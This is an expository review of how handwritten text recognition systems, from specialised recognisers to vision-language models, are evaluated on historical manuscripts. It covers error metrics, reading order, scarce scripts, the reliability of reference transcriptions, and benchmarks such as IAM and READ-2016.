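# Measuring how well AI reads handwritten historical documents

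## How machines read old handwriting and how they are scored

Handwritten text recognition (HTR) is the conversion of an image of handwriting into machine-readable text. In *End-to-End Page-Level Assessment of Handwritten Text Recognition*, Vidal, Toselli and colleagues (2023) estimate that the world's archives and libraries hold billions of historical manuscripts. Many have been scanned, but nobody can search a scan for a name or load its figures into a spreadsheet until a person or a program has transcribed it. Specialised recognisers, which learn from transcribed pages and only transcribe, now do some of this work. More recently, people have also used general vision-language models, which take images and text as input, produce text, and need no training on the collection being transcribed.

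Researchers test such a system by running it on images of pages that a person has already transcribed, then counting the differences between its output and the human transcription, called the reference transcription or ground truth. They usually report the result as a percentage, either the character error rate (CER) or the word error rate (WER). How to interpret these rates depends on how researchers treat commas, capitals, abbreviations and the order of the lines, and not all researchers treat them the same way.

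### Why old handwriting is hard

Handwritten letters, unlike printed ones, do not repeat exactly. A hand is the handwriting of one writer, or a style of writing taught at one time and place. Skill in reading one hand carries over only partly to another. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) deals with royal edicts and petitions in Old Nepali, mostly from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The edicts have a consistent layout, but differences in handwriting, scribal style and type of pen still make recognition harder.

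Medieval Latin scribes also abbreviated words in several ways, which Camps, Vidal-Gorène and Vernet (2021) describe in *Handling Heavily Abbreviated Manuscripts*. A special sign could stand for a whole word, such as a mark like the figure 7 for *et*. A small raised letter could show that neighbouring letters had been left out. A scribe could also keep only a few letters of a word, so that *ecclesia* became *eccla*. The same abbreviation can have several expansions, and only the surrounding sentence shows which is meant. For example, *i* can mean *ita*, *illa* or *infra*, and sometimes *prima* or *una*. In the thirteenth-century Paris manuscript that Camps and colleagues studied, about 47% of the words contained an abbreviation, against 10 to 20% in Old French epics of the period. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026)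 cites a case from earlier work in which a system expanded *dia* to *diaconus* (deacon) instead of the correct *diabolus* (devil).

Spelling also varied. An eighteenth-century English letter-writer might shorten *received* to *recd* and capitalize *Letter*, and neither is a mistake. A program that relies on a modern dictionary will wrongly change such forms.

The state of the page can also make handwriting harder to read. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza, 2025) lists ink marks, stains and bleed-through, which is ink showing from the other side of the sheet. For Greek manuscripts and papyri, *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) adds irregular word division and the small amount of training material for each hand. Marginal notes pose a different problem, since someone has to decide whether they belong to the text. In *ATHAAR*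 (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, a scribe split one word between the text column and the margin, so part of the margin is main text. The dataset's rules leave independent marginal notes out of the reference transcription, so a system that transcribed one would score lower.

### Two kinds of system

The older design is a pipeline that starts with layout analysis, in which a program finds the blocks of text on the page and the lines within them, and cuts out an image of each line. A recogniser then processes the lines one at a time. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) explains the most common method, connectionist temporal classification. The program treats the line as a row of narrow vertical strips, and for each strip a neural network gives a probability to every character in its alphabet and to a "blank". Taking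 the most likely option in each strip might yield *rr-e-cc-dd*, with hyphens for the blanks. The program merges the repeats and then drops the blanks, leaving *recd*. A real double letter is kept because a blank separates the two letters. Finally, the program joins the lines in the order that the layout step gave them.

In *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription*, Kovács and Luger (2026) built a system of this type for papal letters of the early thirteenth century. One of their recognisers has 12.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and took about 52 minutes to train on one graphics processor. However, it had 10,525 transcribed lines to learn from, and few collections have that many.

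A vision-language model does away with the separate steps. The user supplies a picture of the whole page and an instruction in ordinary language. Crosilla and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for the handwritten text only, with its line breaks kept and its spelling and grammar left alone. One part of the model encodes the image as numbers. Another part writes the transcription in small pieces called tokens, typically words or fragments of words, and each piece depends on the image and on everything written so far. With *x* for the image and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ for the successive pieces, the probability of a transcription is

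P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

The model continues until it produces an end marker. Nobody has to mark out lines or train anything. Griesshaber and Streb (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, regard this as the main advance for their material, which is printed. Custom pipelines need labelled data and uniform pages, and the makers of an earlier patent database had to retrain part of their pipeline whenever the layout changed.

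The designs overlap. The network in *DAN* (2022) is a specialised recogniser whose only task is transcription, but it takes in a whole page and outputs the text in sequence, much as a vision-language model does.

### Guessing an unclear letter

Both designs use knowledge of the language where the ink is doubtful, as human readers do. In a pipeline this knowledge can be a separate component. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues write the task as a search for the text *y* that gives the highest value of

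P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*)

The first factor measures how well the text fits the image. The second comes from a language model and measures how likely the text is without reference to the image. Suppose a blot covers part of the third letter of *recd*, and the first factor is 0.6 for *recd* and 0.4 for *reed*. A language model trained on modern English might make *reed* ten times as probable as *recd*. The products then favour *reed* by 4 to 0.6, and the system outputs a word the writer never wrote. A language model trained on eighteenth-century letters would probably reverse the result.

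The language model is often an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each character or word from the few that precede it. In a procedure called beam search, the program keeps several candidate readings as it moves along the line instead of choosing one at each strip. Tarride and Kermorvant (2024), in *Revisiting N-Gram Models*, added a model of character sequences, with an adjustable weight, to a line recogniser for Norwegian letters of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This lowered CER from 9.72% to 8.23% and WER from 27.78% to 21.65%. But a model of whole words made a second, stronger recogniser worse, raising WER from 22.07% to 27.02%. On the papal registers, Kovács and Luger got a modest gain from a word model, which lowered WER from 14.7% to 13.0%.

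A vision-language model has no such separate weight to adjust. Its knowledge of language and its ability to read images sit in the same network, and much of that knowledge comes from modern text. This helps it read a stained page, but it can also lead it to replace the words on the page with plausible ones. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reading or Guessing?* with printed Ancient Greek and Arabic text. They scrambled letters within the text and rendered the result as a clean image, so the letters were legible but the correct transcription was nonsense. At the strongest scrambling in Greek, CER rose by a median of 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for five vision-language models, compared with 2.8 and 6.1 points for two traditional recognisers. The experiment does not fully separate guessing from the possibility that the models find unfamiliar letter sequences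 harder to make out. Increasing model size alone does not seem to solve the problem, since *DiploMat* (2026) cites research on 24 models in which reliance on prior expectations did not decrease with scale.

Pipelines can also add text that is not on the page. One of the recognisers that Kovács and Luger trained wrote *Berengarie* where the register has only *B.*, because it had learned from transcriptions in which editors had expanded the initial. When they retrained it on transcriptions that kept initials as written, the CER on the affected lines fell from 10.2% to 5.4%.

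### Counting the errors

The character error rate is

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted characters, D the number of reference characters missing from the output, I the number of extra characters in the output, and N the length of the reference in characters, spaces included. The numerator is the smallest number of such edits that turns one text into the other, also called the Levenshtein distance. The word error rate is the same fraction with words in place of characters. In the usual computation a word is whatever stands between two spaces.

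An invented line from an eighteenth-century letter, *I recd yr Letter, and am glad he is well*, has 40 characters and ten words. If a line recogniser returns *I reed yr Letter and am glad she is well*, the output has an *e* for a *c* (a substitution), no comma (a deletion) and an extra *s* (an insertion), so CER is 3/40, or 7.5%. Three of the ten words differ, so WER is 30%.

One of those three words is *Letter*, which counts as an error only because the reference has *Letter,* with the comma attached. The missing comma adds 2.5 points to the CER and 10 points to the WER. *DAN* avoids this by treating punctuation marks as separate words. The line then has eleven words, *Letter* is correct, and the missing comma is one error in eleven. Neither rate accounts for meaning. *She* in place of *he* adds as much to both rates as the missing comma, although it changes who is well.

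A vision-language model might instead return *I received your letter, and am glad he is well*. Many readers would prefer this version, but it has six inserted letters and one wrong capital when compared with a diplomatic transcription, which keeps the spelling, abbreviations and punctuation of the page. Its CER is therefore 17.5%, more than twice that of the line with the wrong person in it. The CER would be 0% if the same output were compared with an edited text that expands abbreviations and modernises capitals.

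Researchers often normalise both texts before scoring, converting them to a standard form so that the score ignores irrelevant differences. The last two columns below show the effect of lowercasing everything and deleting punctuation, which leaves a reference of 39 characters.

| Output | CER | WER | CER after normalisation | WER after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I recd yr Letter and am glad he is well* | 2.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
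| *I reed yr Letter and am glad she is well* | 7.5% | 30% | 5.1% | 20% |
| *I received your letter, and am glad he is well* | 17.5% | 30% | 15.4% | 20% |

Studies differ a good deal in what they count as an error, so a 5% error rate in one is not equivalent to 5% in another. Crosilla and colleagues removed line breaks and most punctuation, and ignored capitals when computing WER. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) worked on a mostly typewritten Uruguayan archive. They kept capitals, accents and punctuation, and removed only formatting codes and extra spaces.

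The treatment of abbreviations matters even more and can change which system scores better. Camps and colleagues trained and tested two recognisers on the same Latin manuscript, once with the abbreviations kept and once with them expanded. The first, which works character by character, had a CER of 4.89% on the abbreviated text and 10.59% on the expanded text. The second, which also uses a list of known abbreviations, had a CER of 5.57% on the abbreviated text and 3.76% on the expanded text.

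Both rates can exceed 100%, because N is the length of the reference and the number of insertions has no limit. If a model transcribes the invented line perfectly and then repeats *and am glad he is well* twice more, it adds 46 characters and twelve words, which makes the CER 115% and the WER 120%. Vidal and colleagues point out that the rate is therefore not a probability of error, and that subtracting it from 100% does not give a proper accuracy.

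Karamolegkou and colleagues found such loops in 0.1 to 1.5% of the Arabic outputs of their vision-language models and in none from the traditional recognisers. A few failed pages can greatly raise the average error rate. On the Uruguayan archive, the open model Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72% and a mean of 11.17%. Gardella and colleagues attribute the gap to occasional large failures among mostly accurate transcriptions. Some studies also correct for length. Crosilla and colleagues adjusted each output to the length of the reference before scoring, which may be why none of their published rates reaches 100%.

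### Scoring lines and scoring pages

The traditional test is at line level. The recogniser receives an image of a single line with its boundaries already marked, and the researcher compares the output with the reference for that line, so the lines cannot end up in the wrong order. Vidal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field regarded line-level recognition as practically solved or close to it. But archives hold whole pages, and a person or a program must still find the lines and put them in order.

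CER and WER compare two texts from beginning to end, so a passage in the wrong place counts as missing in one spot and extra in another. One page that Vidal and colleagues examined, from the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, has two short columns. The program read straight across both, so the WER was 70% even though every word was right.

A bag-of-words WER, which ignores position, helps separate misread words from words that are merely in the wrong place. It sums the differences between each distinct word's counts in the reference and in the output, adds the difference in total length between the two texts, and divides the result by twice the number of words in the reference. The total is halved because a wrong word counts twice, once as a missing word and once as an extra one. For a set of eighteenth-century Finnish court records, the ordinary WER was 72.4% and the bag-of-words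 WER 26.7%. The corresponding character error rates were 50.8% and 8.5%. The ordinary rates were so much higher because the layout step had mixed up the lines of facing pages. A version that first assigned each line to the left or right page lowered the ordinary WER to 36.5% with no change in word recognition.

Other versions of the measure are less strict. The bag-of-words rate in Crosilla and colleagues counts only missing reference words, so it does not penalize extra words.

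A system can also get a better ordinary WER despite leaving out more text. Vidal and colleagues compared a pipeline with a network that reads whole paragraphs or pages, using German council minutes from 1470 to 1805. The network had the better ordinary WER (31.5% against 33.5%) but the worse bag-of-words WER, which ignores word order (29.9% against 26.4%). The network had skipped nearly all the marginal notes, while the pipeline had read them but put them in the wrong place.

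Sometimes a page has no single correct reading order. *End-To-End Measure for Text Recognition* (2019) therefore offers a CER with settings, which lets users penalise mistakes in order or ignore them if they only want to find words. In *The Character Error Vector*, Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026) argue that CER has no meaning once a program has divided a page badly enough. They count the characters on the whole page, ignoring sequence, and split the error into layout and recognition parts. Vidal and colleagues had rejected this kind of count, known as a bag of characters, as deceptive because quite different words can share the same letters. Bourne and colleagues reply that the errors are unlikely to cancel out over the hundreds or thousands of characters on a page. Their argument seems reasonable for locating the source of a problem, but less so for ranking two good transcriptions.

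Reading order matters more with vision-language models because they routinely take whole pages. *CHURRO* (2025) reports major reading-order errors in 42% of a sample of 50 outputs from Qwen 2.5 VL, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, when tested zero-shot (without training on examples from the collection). After fine-tuning (further training on such examples), the share was 16%. Bourne and colleagues found that pipelines did better than the end-to-end models they tried on 49 pages of a printed nineteenth-century newspaper.

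Even within one study, the error rate can depend on the unit of scoring. The recogniser with the 14.7% WER on the papal registers had a CER of 7.1%, but Kovács and Luger note that this covers only the 82% of test lines that were long enough and that their program could match to the reference. The CER was 15.9% over each page's main text block, with marginal notes, headings and errors in text order included.

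### The long tail

Accuracy is lower for the long tail, the many scripts, languages and hands that each have few surviving or transcribed pages. In the results by language in *CHURRO*, where 100 is a perfect match, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 80.0 for English, 24.6 for Khmer, 18.0 for Japanese and 15.8 for Sanskrit. Japanese is included because its historical handwriting belongs to the long tail, even though the language is widely used today.

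Part of the reason is a lack of training material. Cutting the training set from 10,525 lines to 1,052 raised the WER on the papal registers from 14.7% to 28.9%. In figures collected by Kovács and Luger, CATMuS, a general recogniser for medieval hands, had a CER of 4.7% on manuscripts it had seen in training and 13.1% on others. Newer designs may suffer more. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) notes that the loss from scarce or dissimilar data becomes steeper as architectures grow more complex and build in fewer assumptions. Local training can make a large difference. Crosilla and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 50 pages of the German council minutes and found a CER of 71.17%, while a pipeline that Vidal and colleagues had trained on the same minutes had a CER of 13.7% on a different 50 pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the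 comparison is weak evidence about current models.

The same shortage weakens the tests. Scoring a system requires a reference transcription made by someone who can read the handwriting. Where few people can, the test set is likely to be a handful of pages, perhaps by a single scribe, with nobody to check the transcription, even though expert readers do disagree. A fair test also has to use pages that the system wasn't trained on, so each transcribed page can serve only one of the two purposes. Camps and colleagues had 1,861 transcribed lines in all and tested their complete system on a single leaf.

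Small tests also leave real differences undetected. Kovács and Luger had only 31 test lines on which editors had expanded an initial, though some scripts have even fewer lines for testing. Adding a component that labels names lowered the WER on those 31 lines from 9.2% to 8.2%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.7, so the improvement could have been due to chance.

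A good score on known material does not guarantee a good score on new material. *Computing Character Error Rate*, a help page for the widely used transcription platform Transkribus, explains that the CER reported at the end of training comes from pages set aside for validation. It recommends a further test on new pages before running a model on a whole collection. For the long tail of material that few experts can read, this test requires more transcription from those same experts. Confidence scores for each word could help them focus on the uncertain ones, but checking whether the scores are well calibrated also requires reference transcriptions.

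## How reference transcriptions are made and how far to trust them

Every error rate treats the reference transcription as correct. It may come from a historian's edition, a volunteer project, a paid annotator, an old typed copy, or a machine draft that somebody has corrected. Many of the people who produced these texts did not intend them for testing software, and their editorial habits and mistakes affect the score.

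### Where references come from

The most careful method is to commission a transcription for the purpose. For *ATHAAR*, two native Arabic speakers with expertise in medieval manuscripts each transcribed eight practice pages, which an expert in Arabic philology corrected. They then separately transcribed the same four pages so the team could measure how closely they agreed. After that, they transcribed the full set in weekly batches, and the supervisor approved each batch. A program found the lines on each page, but the annotators corrected the line boundaries and typed the text from the image themselves.

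Crowdsourcing produces more transcriptions but with less of this control. *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (2023) describes a crowdsourced project on French records of official meetings. Contributors transcribed one highlighted line at a time, left it blank if several words were illegible, marked doubtful lines as "uncertain" and skipped pages they could not read. A page took 21 minutes on average. Two people independently transcribed 64% of the pages, one person transcribed 27%, and contributors skipped the other 9%. According to *ATHAAR*, the project used the CER between paired transcriptions to choose lines for its test sets. This keeps out careless work, but it probably also keeps out the hardest lines to read, since two people are likely to differ on them. *ATHAAR* itself left out a manuscript in which 57% of the lines contained illegible text. An error rate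 from such test sets may therefore be too low for the whole collection.

Volunteers may also start from a machine's draft. FromThePage, a platform for collaborative transcription, has introduced drafts by Google's Gemini models. A volunteer who corrects a fluent draft may leave in a wrong word that seems plausible. If somebody later tests a Gemini model on that page and it produces the same wrong word, the word will count as correct. How often this happens is unclear.

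Sometimes a text that can serve as the reference already exists. The project behind *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026), which covers the archive of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, chose its model by running candidates on handwritten sheets and scoring them against typed copies of the same text. This requires no new work from experts. But a typist may have tidied the spelling, or the author may have revised the text between versions, and each change would count as a misreading.

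HTR-United, an online catalogue, lists transcriptions that projects have published for training and testing. When a project trains a recogniser on Transkribus and tests it on pages it has set aside, the same people have usually written both the training text and the reference. If they always misread a letter, the test will not count that misreading as an error.

Publication also creates a risk of contamination, where test pages or their transcriptions end up in a model's training data. MarineLives, a volunteer project, has transcribed depositions from the English High Court of Admiralty. Generative Lives' *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* reports that about 150,000 words of MarineLives' reference text, from 1648 to 1669, are in the November 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that AI developers use for training. A model trained on this text may partly reproduce it from memory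 when tested on the same pages.

### Two correct answers for one line

*Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* places transcriptions on a scale. A graphetic transcription records even the different shapes of the same letter. A graphemic one merges those shapes but keeps the abbreviations. Most readers want a normalised one, which expands abbreviations, separates words and adds accents and modern punctuation. The CATMuS dataset of medieval manuscripts follows the graphemic approach, and *Pre-Editorial Normalization* cites evidence that recognisers trained on graphemic transcriptions perform better on new languages and kinds of text. A likely reason is that a sign is transcribed in much the same way across languages, even when the abbreviation it marks expands differently.

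Other collections follow different rules. *TRIDIS* (2025) combines several sets of medieval and early modern documents, most of them transcribed in a style it calls semi-diplomatic, though it is closer to normalisation. The editors expanded every abbreviation without marking the expansions, modernised punctuation and word spacing, capitalised names, and wrote *j* and *v* where the scribe used *i* and *u* as consonants. The French crowdsourcing project went further and told contributors to correct spelling mistakes.

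In an invented example, a scribe wrote *dms iohannes 7 uxor eius* ("lord John and his wife"). A diplomatic transcription keeps the line as written, while the *TRIDIS* rules turn it into *dominus Johannes et uxor ejus*. Both are correct, but they differ by eight character edits. If a recogniser returns the diplomatic version and is scored against the *TRIDIS* version, its CER is 8/29, or 27.6%. In the reverse case, the CER is 8/24, or 33.3%. The WER is 80% either way. Lowercasing both texts and deleting punctuation would not remove any of the eight edits.

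*TRIDIS* records in its metadata which transcription rules each part follows. Without such a record, anyone who mixes collections will train a recogniser on contradictory transcriptions, and may then test it against a convention missing from its training data.

### The Bullinger letters

The correspondence of the Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger (1504–1575) was transcribed for historians and later used to test handwriting recognition. The dataset contains 3,622 letters by 306 writers, mostly in Latin and early German. Historians had transcribed the letters as continuous paragraphs, expanding abbreviations, adding punctuation and rejoining words split across lines. A line-level recogniser needs the text of each separate line, so an earlier team used Transkribus to divide the letters into lines automatically. This produced more than 100,000 line images, each with a transcription.

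Many of the divisions fell in the wrong place. For example, a writer might put *Zü-* at the end of one line and *rich* at the start of the next, but the historians' text has only *Zürich*. If a program assigns the whole word to the first line, that line's transcription has four letters that are not in its image, and the next line's transcription is missing them. In a test, a recogniser that read both lines perfectly would be marked wrong on both. Training on such lines makes a recogniser less reliable at the edges of a line, and one recogniser trained on these lines tended to drop the first or last word.

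Peer, Scius-Bertrand and Fischer (2025), in *CTC Transcription Alignment of the Bullinger Letters*, tried to repair the line divisions. Their program first runs a strip-by-strip recogniser over every line of a letter. It then joins the strips of all the lines into one sequence and finds the most probable overall alignment of the historians' text with that sequence. The program inserts a line break wherever a line image ends, but it cannot change, add or skip a word. The researchers kept the lines where the program's confidence was above 50% for the first and last six characters, and trained the recogniser further on those.

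To measure the effect, they corrected 100 pages by hand. Fifty follow the historians' rules and fifty are diplomatic, with abbreviations and line-end hyphens as written. They tested three small specialised recognisers:

| Recogniser | CER, historians' rules: before → after | CER, diplomatic: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PyLaia | 7.6% → 6.5% | 18.6% → 17.9% |
| Retsinas et al. | 13.0% → 12.2% | 21.7% → 21.3% |
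| HTRFlor | 15.7% → 14.8% | 22.8% → 22.2% |

Better line breaks helped every recogniser, but by 1.1 points at most. The difference between the two sets of pages is much larger, at 11 points for PyLaia. Peer and colleagues suggest that transcription style may be the reason, since all three recognisers had been trained on expanded and punctuated text and tended to reproduce it. That is plausible, but the two sets contain different pages, one from 20 letters and the other from 49, so harder handwriting could account for part of the gap. Transcribing the same fifty pages under both sets of rules would have shown how much of the gap was due to transcription style.

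Faulty references also affected the alignment. After 15 of its 225 rounds of training, PyLaia placed 89.1% of the diplomatic lines exactly right, compared with 77.3% when fully trained. The recogniser seems to have learned more of the errors in its training text the longer it trained.

### Faulty lines in Arabic-script datasets

Neural networks usually learn consistent examples first and memorise wrong ones later. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues, 2026) used this tendency to search for errors in reference transcriptions. The researchers trained a small recogniser on each of six datasets until its accuracy on held-out lines stopped improving. They then compared its output with the reference for every line, and a person inspected the lines where the CER exceeded 25%.

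The inspectors found no faults in a Persian dataset or in the test lines of KHATT, a widely used set of modern Arabic handwriting. The table covers the test lines of the other four datasets. Its last two columns show the same recogniser's CER before and after the researchers removed the faulty lines from the test.

| Dataset | Faulty test lines | Of these, wrong transcriptions | CER, all lines | CER, faulty lines removed |
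|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muharaf (historical Arabic) | 126 (9.4%) | 9 | 10.11% | 8.47% |
| Ajami (Hausa and Fulfulde manuscripts) | 86 (9.2%) | 20 | 10.59% | 9.42% |
| PHTI (Pashto) | 72 (1.3%) | 48 | 8.22% | 7.42% |
| NUST-UHWR (Urdu) | 5 (0.5%) | 5 | 6.70% | 6.42% |

The two collections of historical manuscripts have by far the highest share of faulty lines, but few of the faults are misreadings. In Muharaf, 70 of the 126 faulty lines were numerals or in another script, and their transcriptions may have been accurate. Others were stamps, signatures, upside-down images, or images that contained two lines or only part of one. Only nine of the 1,334 test lines, or 0.7%, had a transcription that did not match the handwriting.

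That figure is probably too low. The search finds lines where the recogniser and the reference differ greatly, so a reference with one wrong letter in a line of sixty would normally go unnoticed. In the Ajami test set, the 25% threshold caught only 66% of the faulty lines that the researchers knew of. About four in ten of the lines it flagged there were correctly transcribed but hard to read.

The fall in CER may partly reflect an easier test, because Al-azzawi and colleagues removed faulty lines instead of correcting them. Removing lines with wrong references made the test more accurate, but removing lines that were simply in a script the recogniser had hardly seen made it easier. Still, references clearly matter at this level of accuracy. Removing faulty test lines lowered the CER on Muharaf by 1.6 points, while retraining on cleaned data lowered it by only another 0.2. Two recognisers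 that differ by one point on the original test could easily rank in the opposite order on the cleaned one.

### How far trained readers agree

Checking for gross faults doesn't show how often two competent people would read the same page differently. Few projects have measured this, and *ATHAAR* found no earlier dataset of historical Arabic handwriting that reported it. Its two annotators both transcribed four pages, 127 lines in all, and their versions differed by a CER of 2.6% and a WER of 11.7%. The CER for individual pages ranged from 1.6% to 4.5%, although the pages with the lowest and highest rates are in the same style of script.

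Some of the disagreement could not be settled with certainty. Several Arabic letters share a basic shape and differ only in their dots, which scribes sometimes left out. Some numerals had forms that even an expert could read in more than one way. Here the reference records one defensible reading, and a model that gives another is marked wrong only because it differs from the reference.

The annotators had also trained on the same guide, and the team had chosen pages without tables or diagrams, both of which favour agreement. Scholars from different projects would probably agree less. Still, 2.6% is far below the error of the best model in the same study, Gemini 3 Flash, whose CER ranged from 16.3% to 21.7%. Doubts about the reference cannot explain a gap of that size, but they begin to matter when a model's error rate falls to a few per cent.

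Agreement can be much lower on damaged pages. For *DDVR-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising degraded historical documents, two trained annotators with experience of such material transcribed each page independently. Their agreement on individual characters was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Chance agreement is low when there are many possible characters, so they disagreed on somewhat under 9% of characters. A senior expert then settled the differences. For most published references, readers can't tell how many such decisions were made, except where editors have marked doubtful readings.

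### What "expert human level" means

The claim that a model reads as well as an expert requires an error rate for experts. This claim appears in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, a Generative History post about Humphries and Leddy's test of English documents. Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 1.67% in that test in late 2025. For comparison, the post gives an average CER of 0.95% for experienced typists and 3.2% for novices.

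Those figures come from Grudin (1983), *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, a psychological study of typing errors. Six professional typists copied magazine articles, about 60,000 characters in total, from clean double-spaced typescript, so they had no handwriting to decipher. Their individual error rates ran from 0.4% to 1.9%, with a mean of 0.95%. Extra letters were the most common kind of error, and in a sample that Grudin checked on video, most of these came from one finger hitting two keys.

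Generative History acknowledges that the texts were typewritten and treats the figures as a minimum, on the grounds that people must do worse with handwriting. That is doubtful, because Grudin told the typists to aim for speed and not to worry about errors, whereas a palaeographer works slowly and checks the result. Careful transcribers could have a CER below 0.95% on an easy hand and far above it on a hard one.

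Another benchmark is the 99% accuracy that commercial transcription services guarantee. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) takes this to mean one wrong word in a hundred, while Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* gives it as a character error rate (CER) of 1%. If the errors are scattered, a CER of 1% would put an error in roughly one word in twenty, about five times as many wrong words as the first reading allows. In both sources the guarantee covers only legible text, and it doesn't show how accurate the transcriptions actually are.

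*Unlocking the Archives* reports finding only one study of human error on historical handwriting, *Comparing human and machine performances in transcribing 18th century handwritten Venetian script* (2018). Archivists in Venice had spent two years transcribing names and places from tax records. The researchers trained a recogniser on most of this material, then paid Italian speakers online to transcribe the test images. They discarded the work of contributors whose accuracy fell below 60%. The remaining 8,674 transcriptions had an average CER of 13.3%, against 8.0% for the recogniser. With capitals and punctuation ignored, the figures were 10.5% and 7.2%.

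The recogniser beat the average amateur, but it had the advantage of having learned the archivists' conventions from over 20,000 examples. The study also concludes that the recogniser was not yet as good as the experts. However, the study could not test this, because the archivists' transcriptions were the reference and so had an error rate of zero by definition.

### Student assistants and a model on the same pages

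Griesshaber and Streb came closer to a fair comparison, though on printed pages. They took one page from each of 41 volumes of German patent registers, published between 1877 and 1918, and had two student assistants transcribe them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, transcribed the same pages. The students skipped some patents that the model included, and the researchers at first suspected the model of inventing them. The students also swapped digits, typing 299187 for patent 299178, and repeated or dropped letters.

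The researchers then asked the students to correct their work until no known errors remained, and used the result as the reference. Gemini had the lower CER on 27 pages and the students on 13, with one tie. Of the 1,385 entries in the reference, the model's pipeline matched 1,378 and the students' first version matched 1,358. The students did better on some details, such as the titles of patents, partly because they followed an instruction to use the old long *s*, which the model failed to reproduce. The model also made errors that careless typing does not explain. It completed one entry with four words that were not on the page, and it replaced *Versteinung* with *Verkoksung*, a different German word.

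Griesshaber and Streb call their evidence tentative, and the way they made the reference is one reason for caution. They started from the students' own text, which favours the students wherever one of their errors went unnoticed. But they also used a comparison with Gemini's output to find mistakes and refined their prompts on the same 41 pages, both of which favour the model. An error that the students and the model shared would probably have survived. The students also needed a reading aid for the Gothic type. The study supports the claim that a 2025 model could match or beat student assistants on this source, which is a lower standard than matching an expert reader of manuscripts.

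High-quality transcription was also slow. The first version took about two hours a page, including extracting names, dates and other details, and correcting it took another two.

### The reference as a limit

Suppose that a page has one true text. Let *r* be the error rate of the reference against that text, *m* the error rate of the model against it, and *c* the CER that a test reports, which compares the model with the reference. If all three use the same length as divisor, the properties of edit distance guarantee that

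|*c* − *r*| ≤ *m* ≤ *c* + *r*

The two annotators of *ATHAAR* differed by 2.6%, so their error rates must have averaged at least 1.3%, and more if they shared any mistakes. Suppose the reference's error rate, *r*, is 1.3% and a model's score against it, *c*, is 2%. The model's true error rate could then be anything from 0.7% to 3.3%, so it may be more accurate than the person who made the reference or considerably less accurate, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Even a lower score could not show that the model is more accurate than its reference, because that would require *c* + *r* to be less than *r*, and *c* is never negative.

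If a 10,000-character reference has 130 wrong characters, for example, a model that reads every character correctly gets a CER of 1.3%, while one that matches the reference exactly, mistakes included, gets 0%. A model can score below 1.3% only by reproducing some of the reference's mistakes. This might happen because its training data included the published transcription or other work by the same transcribers, or because the reference began as a machine draft.

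Where the model and the reference differ, another reader can check the image and decide which is right, preferably without knowing which reading came from the model. This takes much less time than a new transcription, but it misses errors that the model and the reference share. It also requires a second person who can read the handwriting, and for many less common kinds of document, nobody is available.

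## Public benchmarks across many languages and scripts

A public benchmark is a fixed set of page images with published reference transcriptions, so different teams can test their systems on the same pages. For most of the field's history, each set came from one source in one language. Newer benchmarks mix dozens of languages and summarise the results in an average, and how researchers compute it can change which system looks best.

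### IAM, RIMES and READ-2016

IAM, first published in 1999, is the standard test for English handwriting. *Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition* (2022) explains that 657 people copied English passages onto forms with the text printed at the top. RIMES, from 2009, contains French letters by about 1,300 writers. The handwriting in both is modern and mostly clear. READ-2016, made for a 2016 competition, contains 450 pages from German council minutes written between 1470 and 1805.

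The error rates that Garrido-Munoz and colleagues collected for single lines from IAM fall from 18.2% in 2009 to 5.1% in 2013 and 3.2% in 2017. The best figure for 2024 is 2.4%, only 0.8 percentage points lower than in 2017, although the recogniser's makers used far more training data, starting with two billion artificial lines.

Errors in the reference transcriptions are one reason for this levelling off. Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu, whose best recogniser had a CER of 3.59%, found lines in IAM with the wrong transcription (*CNN-BiLSTM model for English Handwriting Recognition*, 2023). Garrido-Munoz and colleagues add that the field has overfitted to the test pages of IAM and RIMES. Researchers have compared designs on the same pages for so long that they may have picked the ones that happen to suit those pages. In the figures Garrido-Munoz and colleagues collected, the medium-sized version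 of TrOCR, a well-known recogniser, had a CER of 3.4% on IAM according to its makers and 7.3% when another team re-implemented it.

Some researchers have tried to make the old sets harder. In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) built a benchmark of modern handwriting and formulas partly from public data, including IAM, and discarded the samples that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B read easily. This filter probably also raises the share of faulty reference transcriptions, because it keeps lines that the model read correctly but appeared to fail because the reference was wrong.

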